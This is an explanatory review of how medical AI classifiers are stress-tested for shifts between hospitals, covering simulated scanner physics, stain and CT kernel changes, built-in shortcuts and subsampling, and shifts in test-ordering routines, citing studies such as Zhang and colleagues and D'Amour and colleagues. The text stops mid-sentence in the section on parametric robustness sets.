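Some researchers publish sets of corrupted images so that others can compare models on the same test. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced MediMeta-C, a set for models that combine images and text. It applies seven corruptions at five severities to several kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays, mammograms, retinal photographs and microscope images of blood cells. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026), which uses the same set, lists the corruptions as motion blur, zoom blur, two types of noise, pixelation, and changes in brightness and contrast.

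Using the same list of corruptions for every kind of image makes results easy to compare, but some of the combinations make little physical sense. Zoom blur imitates a camera moving towards its subject during the exposure, which has no obvious counterpart in a chest X-ray. *RobustMedSAM* (2026), a study of models that outline organs and tumours, partly avoids this problem by matching some corruptions to the machine. For example, it adds speckle to ultrasound images and Rician noise to MRI scans. Rician noise arises from the way an MRI scanner combines its measurements. Choosing a suitable type of noise still doesn't establish how much of it a particular hospital's machine produces.

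### Simulating the physics of image formation

A more realistic test simulates how the image is produced. The tester changes a setting, such as the timing of an MRI scan, and calculates the resulting image.

For one common type of MRI scan, the brightness S of a point in the image is approximately

S = PD · sin α · (1 − E) / (1 − E cos α) · exp(−TE/T2*), where E = exp(−TR/T1).

PD, T1 and T2* are properties of the tissue. PD is roughly its water content, while T1 and T2* are times that describe how fast its magnetisation recovers and fades, respectively. The flip angle α, the repetition time TR and the echo time TE are scanner settings. With a map of the tissue properties, a tester can calculate how the same brain would look in a scan at any combination of these settings.

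Suppose white matter has a T1 of 830 milliseconds and a PD of 0.7, and grey matter has a T1 of 1,330 milliseconds and a PD of 0.8. At a flip angle of 15° and a short echo time, white matter appears about 20% brighter than grey matter when TR is 15 milliseconds, but the two are almost equally bright when TR is 100 milliseconds. Ordinary contrast adjustment cannot imitate this change because it treats all pixels of the same brightness alike, whatever tissue they show.

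*The role of MRI physics in brain segmentation CNNs* (2021) simulated scans across a range of repetition times from the tissue maps of 27 people. *Physics-informed brain MRI segmentation* (2020) made 121 versions of each person's scan in the same way. Both studies concern networks that outline brain tissue, but someone could use the same simulated scans to test a diagnostic classifier.

Hospitals seldom record the tissue maps that these calculations need. *Physics-informed self-supervised generation of digital brain MRI phantoms from weighted images* (2026) trains a network to estimate them from ordinary scans, and a simulator then uses the maps to produce images with different scanner settings. The images looked anatomically plausible for three types of scan, but this is a lower standard than matching a real scan of the same person. The virtual imaging trials in *Objective Task-based Evaluation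 of Quantitative Medical Imaging Methods* (2025) simulate the patients as well as the scanner.

#### Microscope slides

Pathologists colour thin slices of tissue with two dyes, haematoxylin (blue-purple) and eosin (pink), and laboratories differ in the strength and shade of both. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, simulate these differences with the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the amount of dye to the light it absorbs. If I is the light that reaches the camera and I₀ the light from the lamp, the optical density is

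OD = −log(I/I₀) ≈ i_H s_H + i_E s_E + a small remainder.

The vectors s_H and s_E describe the colours of the two dyes, and i_H and i_E are the amounts of each at that point. The researchers estimate all four from the slide, replace either the colours or the amounts with those of another laboratory's stain, and calculate the new image.

The replacement values came from real slides in a public library of tissue that had gone through 13 staining procedures. They represented four conditions: weak dye, strong dye, two very similar colours and two very different ones. Each of 306 models then predicted microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of bowel tumours that affects treatment, from the slides of 738 patients. The gap between a model's highest and lowest AUROC across the original slides and the four simulated stains ranged from 0.007 to 0.079.

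Models with a higher AUROC on the original slides were only slightly more stable (r = −0.22), so a developer who chose a model by its internal AUROC could easily pick an unstable one. The simulation changes only colour, so it probably understates some differences between laboratories. Schoenpflug and colleagues note that differences in slide preparation can also alter the visible structure of the tissue.

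#### CT scans, and a comparison with real ones

A CT scanner uses a filter called a reconstruction kernel to turn raw X-ray measurements into an image. A soft kernel gives a smooth image, while a sharp one preserves fine detail but also more noise. A tester who has the raw measurements can rebuild the same scan with a different kernel instead of simulating the change. *Are Quantitative Features of Lung Nodules Reproducible* (2019) used raw data from 23 chest scans to make 320 versions of each, combining four dose levels, ten kernels and eight slice thicknesses. Only the lower doses were simulated. Testers who have only the finished images must simulate the kernel change too.

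Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, measured how real and imitated kernels affect a network that finds lung nodules and estimates their size. The real data were pairs of images showing 155 nodules. Each pair came from the same raw scan, with one image made using a soft kernel and the other using a sharp kernel. Changing the kernel altered the estimated diameter by 0.27 mm on average and moved 8 nodules (5.2%) across a size limit of 6 or 8 mm, which would change the recommended follow-up. The network's confidence that a nodule was present did not change significantly.

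The simulated kernel changed the diameter by about 1 mm, nearly four times as much as the real one. But a measure of fine texture changed about eight times as much in the real images as in the simulated ones. The simulation was therefore too strong in its effect on diameter and too weak in its effect on texture, and no single severity setting could have corrected both errors. It did match the real kernel in affecting the network's output for size much more than its output for detection.

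The comparison is limited because Soliman tested one network, used different patients for the real and simulated images, and had not calibrated the simulation to that scanner's kernels. Better calibration might produce a closer match. How well simple changes in brightness or blur approximate a real change of scanner needs to be tested separately.

### Which severity matches a real hospital?

The severity levels in a perturbation test are usually arbitrary. Nobody knows whether the third level of blur is milder or harsher than the blur in a particular hospital's images, so a 0.05 drop in AUROC at that level does not predict the drop at that hospital.

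The choice of severity can change which model looks better. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 classifiers of everyday images, using an image generator to apply 14 changes, such as snow or a painted style, at five levels of severity. With the painted style, a standard vision transformer did better than the other designs at low severity but worse at high severity. With a cartoon style, the models ranked in the same order at every level. If medical classifiers behave like this, two testers who choose different severities could recommend different products.

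Dünkel and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy at each strength instead of a single average. They also record a failure point for each image, which is the lowest strength at which the classifier gets it wrong:

s* = min{s : f(X(s)) ≠ c}

Here X(s) is the image at strength s, f(X(s)) is the class the model predicts, and c is the correct class. Failures accumulated gradually as snow increased but came abruptly with the cartoon style, mostly around strength 1.5. An average over all strengths would hide such a sudden failure.

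Dünkel and colleagues also compared generated images of bad weather with real photographs. One classifier's accuracy stayed at about 95% up to strength 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0, but even at 3.0, the highest strength, it was higher than on the real photographs. They suggest that the real photographs also differed in quality, size and noise. If those differences caused much of the loss of accuracy on the real photographs, making the generated snow heavier would be the wrong way to match it. The same problem could arise at a hospital where a new scanner comes with different patients and a different way of positioning them.

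A tester can narrow the range of plausible severities by measuring real images. Schoenpflug and colleagues, for example, took their dye values from real slides, although those slides might not resemble the ones at the next laboratory. A sample of images from the new hospital is a better source. The tester can compare their noise and sharpness with those of the training images without knowing any patient's diagnosis. Soliman found that four such pixel measurements could distinguish kernels in real CT images with an AUROC of about 0.95. The kernel label stored with the file may not be enough, because some reconstructions with the same label looked quite different.

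### The model may have practised the test

Developers routinely train image classifiers on randomly rotated, mirrored, brightened and darkened copies of the training images. This practice, called augmentation, helps a classifier ignore differences unrelated to the disease. Stress tests usually use the same alterations, so a pass may show only that the classifier was trained on them.

Islam and colleagues also trained copies of their networks on images with altered gamma, contrast and brightness. These copies had steadier error rates under the same three perturbations, and the benefit was particularly clear for a convolutional network. This would help at a hospital whose images differ mainly in brightness, but it is much weaker evidence that the network could cope with a different reconstruction kernel or a patient who moved during the scan.

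However, a model can fail even on the kinds of alteration used in its training. Young and colleagues trained their model with rotation and changes in brightness and contrast, yet the same kinds of change still reversed many of its results. They suggest this is because there are infinitely many possible rotations and training covers only some of them. Failure on a familiar alteration is therefore a serious warning, and a pass is only weak evidence that the model will handle unfamiliar ones.

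A tester can reduce this problem by asking the developer for a full list of the augmentations used in training and testing with alterations that are not on it. The list may be hard to get for a commercial product or for a model that builds on another company's network. Developers who run their own tests can leave one type of alteration out of training and use it in the stress test, as long as they do not then revise the model until it passes.

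### Stress tests for large multimodal models

Researchers also use the term "stress test" for checks on large multimodal models, which are general-purpose AI models that accept both text and images. In medicine, these tests often start from exam questions that come with a picture. The tester may remove the picture from all the questions or only from those a doctor could not answer without it. Other tests reorder the answer options, replace some of the wrong ones, or swap the picture for one that supports a different answer. Another kind checks whether the model's written reasoning describes things that are in the picture.

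These tests can expose a model that guesses from the wording of the question, but none of them represents a change of site. Swapping the picture changes the correct answer as well as the image, whereas a change of scanner would leave the patient's diagnosis as it was. The exam questions also differ from hospital work. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of tests for language models, notes that test datasets do not always match routine clinical data in structure or completeness.

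## Altering the mix of patients and the link between features and diagnosis

Two hospitals with identical scanners can still differ in their patients' ages, in how common a disease is, or in how strongly a measurement is associated with the diagnosis. A tester can simulate these differences by dropping some patients from a dataset, or by adding a feature whose link with the diagnosis varies between sites. Both techniques also work on numerical data, such as blood pressure and age.

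In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) used both kinds of alteration to test whether training methods designed for robustness produce models that stay accurate at a new site. They altered both the training and test data, so they were testing training methods rather than a finished product. They also ran every method on unaltered data from a new site, so readers can compare synthetic shifts (those a tester creates) with real ones.

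### The patients and the training methods

The first dataset came from eICU, a public database of intensive care records from US hospitals. The task was to use data from the first 48 hours of a stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. Like a diagnostic classifier, the model gives each patient a score for a yes-or-no outcome, although it forecasts an event rather than diagnosing a condition. Of the 30,680 patients, 11.5% died.

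Zhang and colleagues treated each region of the country as a site. They trained on the Midwest (10,985 patients), the West (4,527) and the Northeast (2,495), and tested on the South (10,827). They used another 1,846 patients, from hospitals with no recorded region, as a validation site for choosing settings. One passage of the paper lists the South among the training regions, but the tables consistently show it as the test region. The South looked the most distinct, since 20.8% of its patients were African American, compared with 2.4% to 8.3% in the training regions.

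The second dataset combined four public collections of chest X-rays. The training images came from Boston and Stanford, the validation images from the NIH, and the test images from a hospital in Alicante, Spain. The share labelled with pneumonia was 7.4% in Boston, 2.5% at Stanford, 1.3% at the NIH and 4.9% in Alicante.

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the pooled training data. The researchers compared it with seven methods that also use the information about which site each patient came from. One of them minimises the error at whichever training site has the highest error. Another, called VREx, adds a penalty when the errors R_e at the training sites e differ from one another:

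minimise Σ R_e + λ · Var(R_e)

Most of these methods are based on the idea that a real sign of disease should work equally well everywhere, so a model whose performance varies between training sites is probably using a shortcut. A larger λ enforces equal performance across those sites more strictly.

For comparison, the researchers also trained one model on the test site's own patients and one on patients from all sites. They repeated each search for good settings five times and averaged the results. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below come from models they selected using held-out patients from the training sites.

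### Three ways to build in a shortcut

The simplest alteration gives the model a copy of the answer that is sometimes wrong. The new feature X′ equals the outcome Y, except that the tester flips it with a probability p_e that depends on the site:

X′ = 1 − Y with probability p_e, and X′ = Y otherwise.

In the three training regions, p_e was β − 0.1, β and β + 0.1, where β was 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. In the South it was 0.9. With β = 0.1, the copy is wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the training regions and for 90% in the South. The AUROC of such a feature by itself is 1 − p_e, so it would be about 0.9 in training and 0.1 in the South.

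A second alteration distorts an existing measurement, the patient's weight on admission. The recorded weight X̃ becomes

X′ = X̃ + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean λ_e·y and standard deviation 0.5.

Here y is +1 for patients who die and −1 for those who survive, so a positive λ_e makes dying patients appear heavier and survivors lighter. (This λ_e is unrelated to the penalty λ above.) This shift simulates a hospital where sicker patients have more extreme values of some measurement. The training regions had λ_e values of β − δ, β and β + δ, and the South had −1, which reverses the link. The paper reports results for β of 1 or 2 and δ of 0.5 or 1.

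These are very large effects. If the researchers added the noise after scaling weights to a standard deviation of 1, as the strength of the results suggests, then at λ_e = 2 the average weights of patients who died and patients who survived differ by four standard deviations. If the standard deviation were 20 kg, the difference would be 80 kg.

The third alteration, biased subsampling, adds no feature. The tester drops patients until the outcome is as common as desired in a group. Let τ be the current share of patients with the outcome and μ the target share. If τ is too high, the tester drops each patient who has the outcome with probability

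1 − [(1 − τ)/τ] · [μ/(1 − μ)].

If τ is too low, the tester drops each patient without the outcome with probability

1 − [τ/(1 − τ)] · [(1 − μ)/μ].

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease and the tester wants to cut its prevalence from 20% to 10%. The first formula gives the probability of removing each diseased patient as 1 − (0.8/0.2)(0.1/0.9) = 0.556. On average, about 89 of the 200 diseased patients remain alongside all 800 healthy ones, and 89 out of 889 is 10%. The formula is 1 − k, where k is the fraction of diseased patients kept, found by solving kτ/(kτ + 1 − τ) = μ.

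Dropping diseased patients at random from a whole test set does not change the AUROC on average, although it does change measures that depend on prevalence, such as the positive predictive value. The AUROC can change if the tester applies the rule to men and women separately with different targets, which creates a link between sex and outcome. Zhang and colleagues set these targets:

| Intensive care region | Death rate, men | Death rate, women |
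|---|---|---|
| Midwest (training) | 80% | 5% |
| West (training) | 70% | 10% |
| Northeast (training) | 60% | 15% |
| No recorded region (validation) | 30% | 30% |
| South (test) | 10% | 50% |

With equal numbers of men and women, a rule that gives every man a high risk and every woman a low one would have an AUROC of 0.88 in the altered Midwest and 0.26 in the altered South. The X-ray targets were less extreme, with pneumonia rates of 20% for men and 2% for women in Boston, 10% and 3% at Stanford, and 5% for both in Spain.

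The researchers ran this test with and without the patient's sex as an input to the model. Without that input, a model might still infer sex from other features, such as height and weight.

Subsampling can discard a lot of data. By the second formula, raising the death rate from the Midwest's overall 9.4% to 80% means dropping about 97% of the survivors. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from having fewer training patients. A tester can check this by training another model after dropping the same number of patients at random.

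### A new region may be no shift at all

On unaltered data, the model trained the ordinary way on the other three regions had an AUROC of 0.879 in the South, compared with 0.852 for the model trained on the South's own patients and 0.878 for the one trained on all regions. The model from elsewhere may have done no worse than the local one because the three training regions together had more patients. Zhang and colleagues conclude that moving to the South probably did not create a shift for this task, even though they had picked it as the most distinct region.

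On the Spanish X-rays, by contrast, a model with ordinary training had an AUROC of 0.718 for pneumonia, compared with 0.841 for a model trained on Spanish images. The gap was smaller when a network learned eight findings together, with an average AUROC of 0.862 compared with 0.894. The size of a real shift therefore depends on both the diagnosis and the hospital.

A second study of eICU supports the finding about regions and shows that it does not extend to single hospitals. In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) trained simple models on 14 measurements and compared each model's AUROC on held-out patients from its own region or hospital with its AUROC in the others. Between regions, the median change was −0.001, and the middle half of the changes ran from −0.017 to 0.016. Between the ten largest hospitals, the median was −0.018,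 and the middle half ran from −0.065 to 0.032. Models trained at one hospital with an unusually low death rate lost a median of 0.087.

Regions probably look so alike because pooling many hospitals averages out their individual habits. The comparison between regions and hospitals is not entirely fair, though, because the regional models had about 4,500 training patients and the hospital models fewer than 1,500. Singh and colleagues also found detectable differences in patients' measurements between all pairs of regions, but these differences had little effect on how well the models ranked patients.

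Losses are larger between some hospitals. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, the AUROC of models that predict death in intensive care fell by between 0.065 and 0.115 when the models were moved from EUH, a hospital dataset, to MIMIC-IV, a dataset from a Boston hospital.

A stable average can also hide harm to some patients. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that pooling varied examples from a new source can conceal groups for which a shortcut is harmful. In the regional comparison by Singh and colleagues, the share of deaths that a model missed typically differed by four percentage points between racial groups, although AUROC barely changed.

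Comparing training methods requires a test site with a harmful shift, because without one, ordinary training will look as robust as any alternative. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular test collections lack such a shift, since the shortcuts in their training data do not become harmful in their test data. Including a locally trained model in the comparison, as Zhang and colleagues did, is a simple way to check whether there is any loss in performance to prevent.

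### What the built-in shortcuts did

The synthetic shifts had much larger effects than the real change of region. The table shows the AUROC in the South, including the best result among the seven robustness methods.

| Alteration | Ordinary training | Best robustness method | Trained on the altered South |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.852 |
| Copied label, β = 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.963 |
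| Copied label, β = 0.3 | 0.694 | 0.726 | 0.963 |
| Copied label, β = 0.1 | 0.305 | 0.400 | 0.963 |
| Distorted weight, β = 1, δ = 1 | 0.556 | 0.655 | 0.959 |
| Distorted weight, β = 1, δ = 0.5 | 0.388 | 0.440 | 0.959 |
| Distorted weight, β = 2, δ = 1 | 0.244 | 0.281 | 0.959 |
| Distorted weight, β = 2, δ = 0.5 | 0.209 | 0.234 | 0.959 |
| Subsampling, sex hidden | 0.766 | 0.782 | 0.886 |
| Subsampling, sex visible | 0.652 | 0.657 | 0.896 |

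An AUROC of 0.209 is far worse than guessing. The models trained on the altered South scored so well because they learned the reversed shortcut, which would not hold elsewhere. The better target is 0.879, the score of a model trained without the shortcut.

The robustness methods produced clear gains only when the built-in link was extreme, and even then the largest gain, from 0.556 to 0.655, left the model far below 0.879. Choosing the best of seven methods after seeing the results also makes the methods look better than they are. On the unaltered data, enforcing similar behaviour across sites more strictly made the models worse, so these methods can reduce performance when there is no shift to guard against.

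The choice of validation patients sometimes mattered more than the training method. When the researchers used the validation site to choose settings, ordinary training on the copied label with β = 0.1 improved from 0.305 to 0.678. The copy was wrong for half the patients at that site, so models that relied on it scored badly there and were not selected. But the researchers had deliberately set the validation site's link between the copied label and the diagnosis to fall between those of the training and test regions, which a developer cannot do without knowing how the next hospital differs.

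More variation between the training regions also helped. With β = 1, raising δ from 0.5 to 1 improved the result of ordinary training from 0.388 to 0.556. At the higher value, weight carried no false signal in one of the three regions, so a model that relied on it made more errors there during training.

### Hiding a patient's sex from the model

In the intensive care data, the link between sex and death created by subsampling reduced performance more when the model received the patient's sex (AUROC 0.652) than when it did not (0.766). Sensitivity was 25 percentage points higher for men than for women when the model did not receive sex, and 53 points higher when it did. The model was worse at detecting deaths among women even though half of the women in the altered South died, compared with a tenth of the men.

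Zhang and colleagues' X-ray results do not clearly support their conclusion that including the subsampled feature reduces performance at the new site. With ordinary training, models had an AUROC of 0.640 on the Spanish images when sex was hidden and 0.669 when it was visible, a difference no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

A likely explanation is that the network could recognise a patient's sex from the X-ray itself. The correlation between being male and a positive prediction was 0.25 with sex hidden and 0.28 with sex visible, although pneumonia was equally common in men and women in the altered Spanish data. In intensive care, the correlation was close to zero when sex was hidden and about 0.10 when it was visible. Deleting a column from the records may therefore not remove a shortcut if the remaining data contain the same information.

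### Shortcuts that the developer can name

Later work has had more success at removing a built-in link with sex. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on the Stanford X-rays. They subsampled the training images so that 95% showed either a man with an effusion or a woman without one. They then tested each network on the original test set, a version with no link between sex and effusion, and a version with the link reversed.

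With ordinary training, the AUROC was 0.79 on the first two test sets and 0.46 on the reversed one. A tester who had only removed the link would have seen no drop in AUROC and might have concluded that the network ignored sex. Reversing the link is a much more sensitive test, although few hospitals are likely to have patients in whom the link is so completely reversed.

As a simple remedy, Müller and Berens balanced the training data by repeating images from the rare combinations, such as women with an effusion. This raised the AUROC to 0.88 on the first two test sets and 0.84 on the reversed one. The improvement included the original test set, so the shortcut had been reducing performance even where it caused no visible drop between test sets.

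They also tried methods that separate disease information from shortcut information inside the network. On retinal scans, they added an artificial noise pattern to most images that showed drusen (deposits under the retina). When they reversed this link, a network trained the ordinary way had an AUROC of 0.74, while one trained with the best combination of balancing and separation had 0.98.

These results look much better than those from the earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, most likely because the methods had more information. Müller and Berens provided the shortcut label for every training image, whereas Zhang and colleagues provided only the site each patient came from. A developer who suspects a particular shortcut and has recorded it can often correct for it by rebalancing, but unrecorded shortcuts are harder to remove.

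Biased subsampling can test measures of bias as well as training methods. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) drops diseased men and healthy women from the training data with probability 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95, producing classifiers whose bias is known in advance. If 40% of each sex had the disease originally, a probability of 0.9 would leave a prevalence of about 6% among men and 87% among women. A useful measure should show more bias as the probability rises. The study also introduces a simpler bias by adding a constant to the log-odds that a finished classifier assigns to women. Adding 1 turns a predicted risk of 20% into one of about 40%.

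### Simulating every hospital from scratch

Dropping patients can only rearrange the cases that a dataset already contains. Segal, Fieggen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Generalisation Gap*, a study from the University of Oxford, generate the patients too. Their software calculates the risk for patient i from a formula that the tester controls:

logit(risk_i) = Σ β_j X_ij + Σ γ_k Z_ik + ε_i

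The X_ij are the patient's features, such as age or a blood result, and each β_j is the strength of a feature's effect. The Z_ik are interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another, and ε_i is random noise. The logit is the logarithm of the odds.

The tester can give each site its own baseline risk, prevalence and values of β_j. Suppose a blood marker has β = 0.8 at one hospital and 0.2 at another. A one-unit rise in the marker then multiplies the odds of disease by about 2.2 at the first hospital and 1.2 at the second. The tester can also make effects differ by age or sex, and let those differences vary by site.

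In the main experiment, Segal and colleagues simulated eight sites and held some out for testing. They gradually increased how much the features' effects varied between sites. Three complex models, each combining many decision trees, lost more and more AUROC at the held-out sites until the loss levelled off. Logistic regression, which adds up the features' effects, lost very little.

This does not mean that a hospital should prefer the simpler model. The experiment measured the drop from internal to external AUROC, and a model that starts higher can lose more and still be better. On a standard dataset from the same software, the best complex model had an AUROC of 0.884 and logistic regression had 0.833, so the complex model could lose about 0.05 more and still match logistic regression. The formula also adds effects on the log-odds, as logistic regression does, which may favour that model.

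To reach a site's target prevalence, the software moves the risk score cut-off above which a simulated patient counts as diseased. Lowering the cut-off turns milder patients into cases, so the diseased patients differ between sites. Rescaling the odds, which exactly corrects a pure change in prevalence, then works only approximately. Subsampling, by contrast, drops diseased patients at random, so the remaining ones stay typical. Two tests that vary prevalence can therefore create different kinds of shift, and a report of either should explain how the tester changed prevalence.

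In some experiments in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) use the recorded features of eICU patients from different hospitals and simulate only the outcomes, so they know a model's true error at the new hospital. The mix of patients is realistic, but the probability of the outcome for given features is the same at every hospital. Segal and colleagues can vary that probability, but their patients are invented, and they acknowledge that the data may lack complex correlations and rare events found in real records.

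### How strong is the shortcut at a real hospital?

These tests work well for checking whether a training procedure can ignore a known shortcut of a given strength. Because the tester sets the strength, they can also show the level at which performance begins to fail. With the copied label, ordinary training was almost unaffected at β = 0.5, clearly worse at 0.3 and worse than chance at 0.1. Real hospitals rarely allow such a comparison because they differ in many ways at once.

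As with the severity of a blur, the tester chooses how strong the change is, so a hospital cannot use the results to predict how much accuracy it will lose. The AUROC of 0.305 resulted from a feature that was right for about 90% of patients in training and wrong for 90% in testing. Zhang and colleagues describe their built-in links as simple and extreme, often involving a single variable, and expect real ones to be subtler and harder to isolate.

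A tester can look up plausible values for features that hospitals record. Sex-specific disease rates at the new hospital would be enough to set the targets for subsampling, and they may be available even if individual records are not. *Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) simulates several hospitals from one institution's data and compares the differences between them with those found in earlier multi-institution studies. The published differences, 8 to 15 years in patients' ages and 20 to 35 percentage points in prevalence, all fall within the simulated range. The paper acknowledges that its simulation cannot model differences in diagnostic criteria or in how staff take measurements.

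Evidence from real intensive care units partly agrees with the synthetic results. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) used records of 400,000 patients from nine databases on three continents. Their method penalizes a model when its predictions are too high on average at one site and too low at another. It helped most at the sites least like the training sites, including a children's hospital in China. Robustness methods also helped mainly under extreme shifts in the synthetic tests, but there researchers chose how strong the shifts were.

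Londschien and colleagues also found that the best strategy changes as a new hospital collects its own data. With very few local patients, the hospital should use the outside model unchanged. With more, it should refit that model to local patients, and once it has enough, the outside data add nothing. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that a model trained at the test site beat the robustness methods in almost all cases. Such a model may still rely on local shortcuts, as the models trained on the altered South did, and could fail if the hospital's patients or routines change.

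## Altering how records are collected, and searching for the most harmful change

A blood result appears in a patient's record only if someone ordered the test, so the record reflects the hospital's routines as well as the patient's condition. A classifier can learn to rely on those routines, and may then fail at a hospital that works differently. A tester can check for this by changing the times in the record or deleting some of the tests. The tester can also set limits on what may change and have a computer search for the most harmful change within them.

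### Traces of hospital routine

*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "clinical presence" for the process that determines when staff see a patient and what they measure. This process carries information because staff tend to order more tests for patients who worry them. It also differs between hospitals because their training, policies and insurance incentives differ.

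Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals have a serious infection. Hospital A orders a certain blood test for 40 of the 50 infected patients and 95 of the other 950. Before anyone sees the result, a patient tested there has a 30% chance of infection (40 out of 135). Hospital B orders the test for everyone on arrival, so a tested patient's chance is still 5%. A classifier from hospital A that treats the order as a warning sign would raise far too many alarms at hospital B, even though infection is equally common at both.

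Jeanselme and colleagues describe this by separating X, everything staff could measure, from X\*, what they did measure. They write O for the set of tests performed and E for the time since the last contact. In a clinical presence shift, only P(O,E) changes. The patients and their diseases stay the same, but P(X\*) and P(Y|X\*), the distributions a classifier learns from, both change. This is a kind of acquisition shift caused by staff decisions rather than by a scanner.

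### Moving the clock in a kidney injury model

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Doctors diagnose it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* tests whether models that predict the injury rely on the timing and choice of blood tests. It uses the records of 703,782 patients from US Department of Veterans Affairs sites, collected between 2011 and 2015 and divided into six-hour periods.

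The models are recurrent neural networks, which process a record in time order and keep a summary of earlier entries. Every six hours, they estimate the risk of kidney injury in the next 48 hours. The researchers trained 15 models, using five random seeds for each of three network designs.

They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity at every threshold. They adjusted this area for prevalence and reported it on a scale up to 100. The 15 models had similar scores, between 34.59 and 36.61.

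The time of day is informative because of how hospitals order creatinine tests. Most patients have one in the morning as part of a broad routine panel. Patients who need closer monitoring have extra tests at other times, often as part of a smaller panel. The test data show the consequences:

| | Midnight–6 am | 6 am–noon | Noon–6 pm | 6 pm–midnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury, all records | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
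| Records with a creatinine test | 3.6% | 3.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Kidney injury, records with a creatinine test | 6.2% | 5.4% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

Kidney injury is about equally common at all hours, but a patient who has a creatinine test in the evening is at higher risk than one who has it before dawn. A model can therefore improve its predictions by combining the hour with the fact that someone ordered the test. This method would stop working at a hospital that did its routine tests in the afternoon.

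D'Amour and colleagues first shifted each patient's whole record in the test data by a fixed number of hours, which kept the order and values of all the measurements. They then also removed every blood test outside the basic metabolic panel, a standard set of seven that includes creatinine, sodium and glucose. A model that relied only on physiology should have given nearly the same predictions as before.

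Performance fell, and the models' scores spread out. These are the results for records from midnight to 6 am:

| Test data | Lowest and highest score of the 15 models | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.42 to 35.63 | 1.21 |
| Time moved | 33.52 to 35.16 | 1.64 |
| Time moved and other tests removed | 32.29 to 34.25 | 1.96 |

The gap also grew in each of the other three periods, although the published range for the whole day narrowed from 2.0 points before the changes to 1.75 points after both. Some of the extra spread in the separate periods reflects differences in network design. From midnight to 6 am, the average loss after both changes was 2.2 points for one design and 1.3 to 1.5 points for the other two. The gap between seeds grew within two of the designs and shrank within the third.

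These losses are modest, but the average score does not show how decisions changed for individual patients. The researchers compared two networks of the same design that differed only in seed, at the times when patients had a creatinine test. When they moved the midnight-to-6 am records to the evening and removed the other tests, one network changed its decision in 2,096 cases and the other in 2,162. Only 722 of these changes were the same in both networks.

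About four in five of the changes removed a warning, so doctors could notice a kidney injury late or not at all. The changes affected about 0.6% of the creatinine tests from that period. The disagreement about which patients were affected is further evidence of underspecification.

D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that neither change is purely operational. Kidney function varies over the day, so the hour has some physiological meaning, and the results of the deleted tests also describe the patient's health. Any good model would therefore lose some performance after the deletions, because it has less information. The experiment doesn't show how the models would perform at a hospital with a different timetable, where routines would differ in less uniform ways.

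As a possible remedy, the researchers trained a network without the time of day as an input. It scored 36.8 on the internal test, slightly above the other models, so removing the time did not hurt performance there. But an extra output attached to this network still predicted the time of day with 85% accuracy, because the other entries in the record contain much of the same information. Similarly, a chest X-ray can reveal a patient's sex even after a developer deletes that column.

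### Searching for the worst change within a limit

The researchers in the kidney experiment chose the changes by hand, and a different change might have done more harm. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) describes how to search for the most harmful one. The tester chooses which routine may change, expresses the change as one or more numbers δ, and sets limits on them. The resulting distributions form a parametric robustness set. The search then finds the δ within those limits that gives the model the highest expected loss.

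They illustrate the method with an invented laboratory test. Half of the patients have a disease (Y = 1) and half do not (Y = 0). The chance that a doctor orders the test is

P(test | Y) = σ(−1 + 2Y), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

This gives 27% for healthy patients and 73% for sick ones. Test results are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −0.5 in healthy patients and 0.5 in sick ones.

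The model uses both whether a test was ordered and its result. It gives every patient without a test a 27% risk, so at a threshold of 50% it classifies them all as healthy. It classifies patients with a test as sick unless the result is below −1, because the order alone suggests disease. Among tested patients, it therefore correctly classifies 93% of sick patients but only 31% of healthy ones. Its overall accuracy is 75%.

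Now let another hospital order more or fewer tests for everyone:

P_δ(test | Y) = σ(−1 + 2Y + δ)

With δ = 1, the rates rise to 50% for healthy patients and 88% for sick ones. Because the shift acts on the log-odds, the probabilities always stay between 0 and 1, and changes to rare and common tests are easier to compare. Ten extra percentage points would be an enormous change for a test that one patient in 10,000 receives, but a modest one for a test that 60% receive.

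The tester can estimate the loss at any δ by reweighting the original patients. At δ = 1, a healthy patient with a test gets a weight of 0.50/0.27 ≈ 1.86, and a healthy patient without one gets 0.50/0.73 ≈ 0.68. Reweighting works well for moderate changes in yes-or-no variables. With large changes, especially in continuous measurements, a few patients can get huge weights and make the estimate very noisy. It is also hard to find the worst δ by reweighting when there are many numbers to adjust.

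Thams and colleagues instead approximate the expected loss by a curve that matches its value, slope and curvature at δ = 0:

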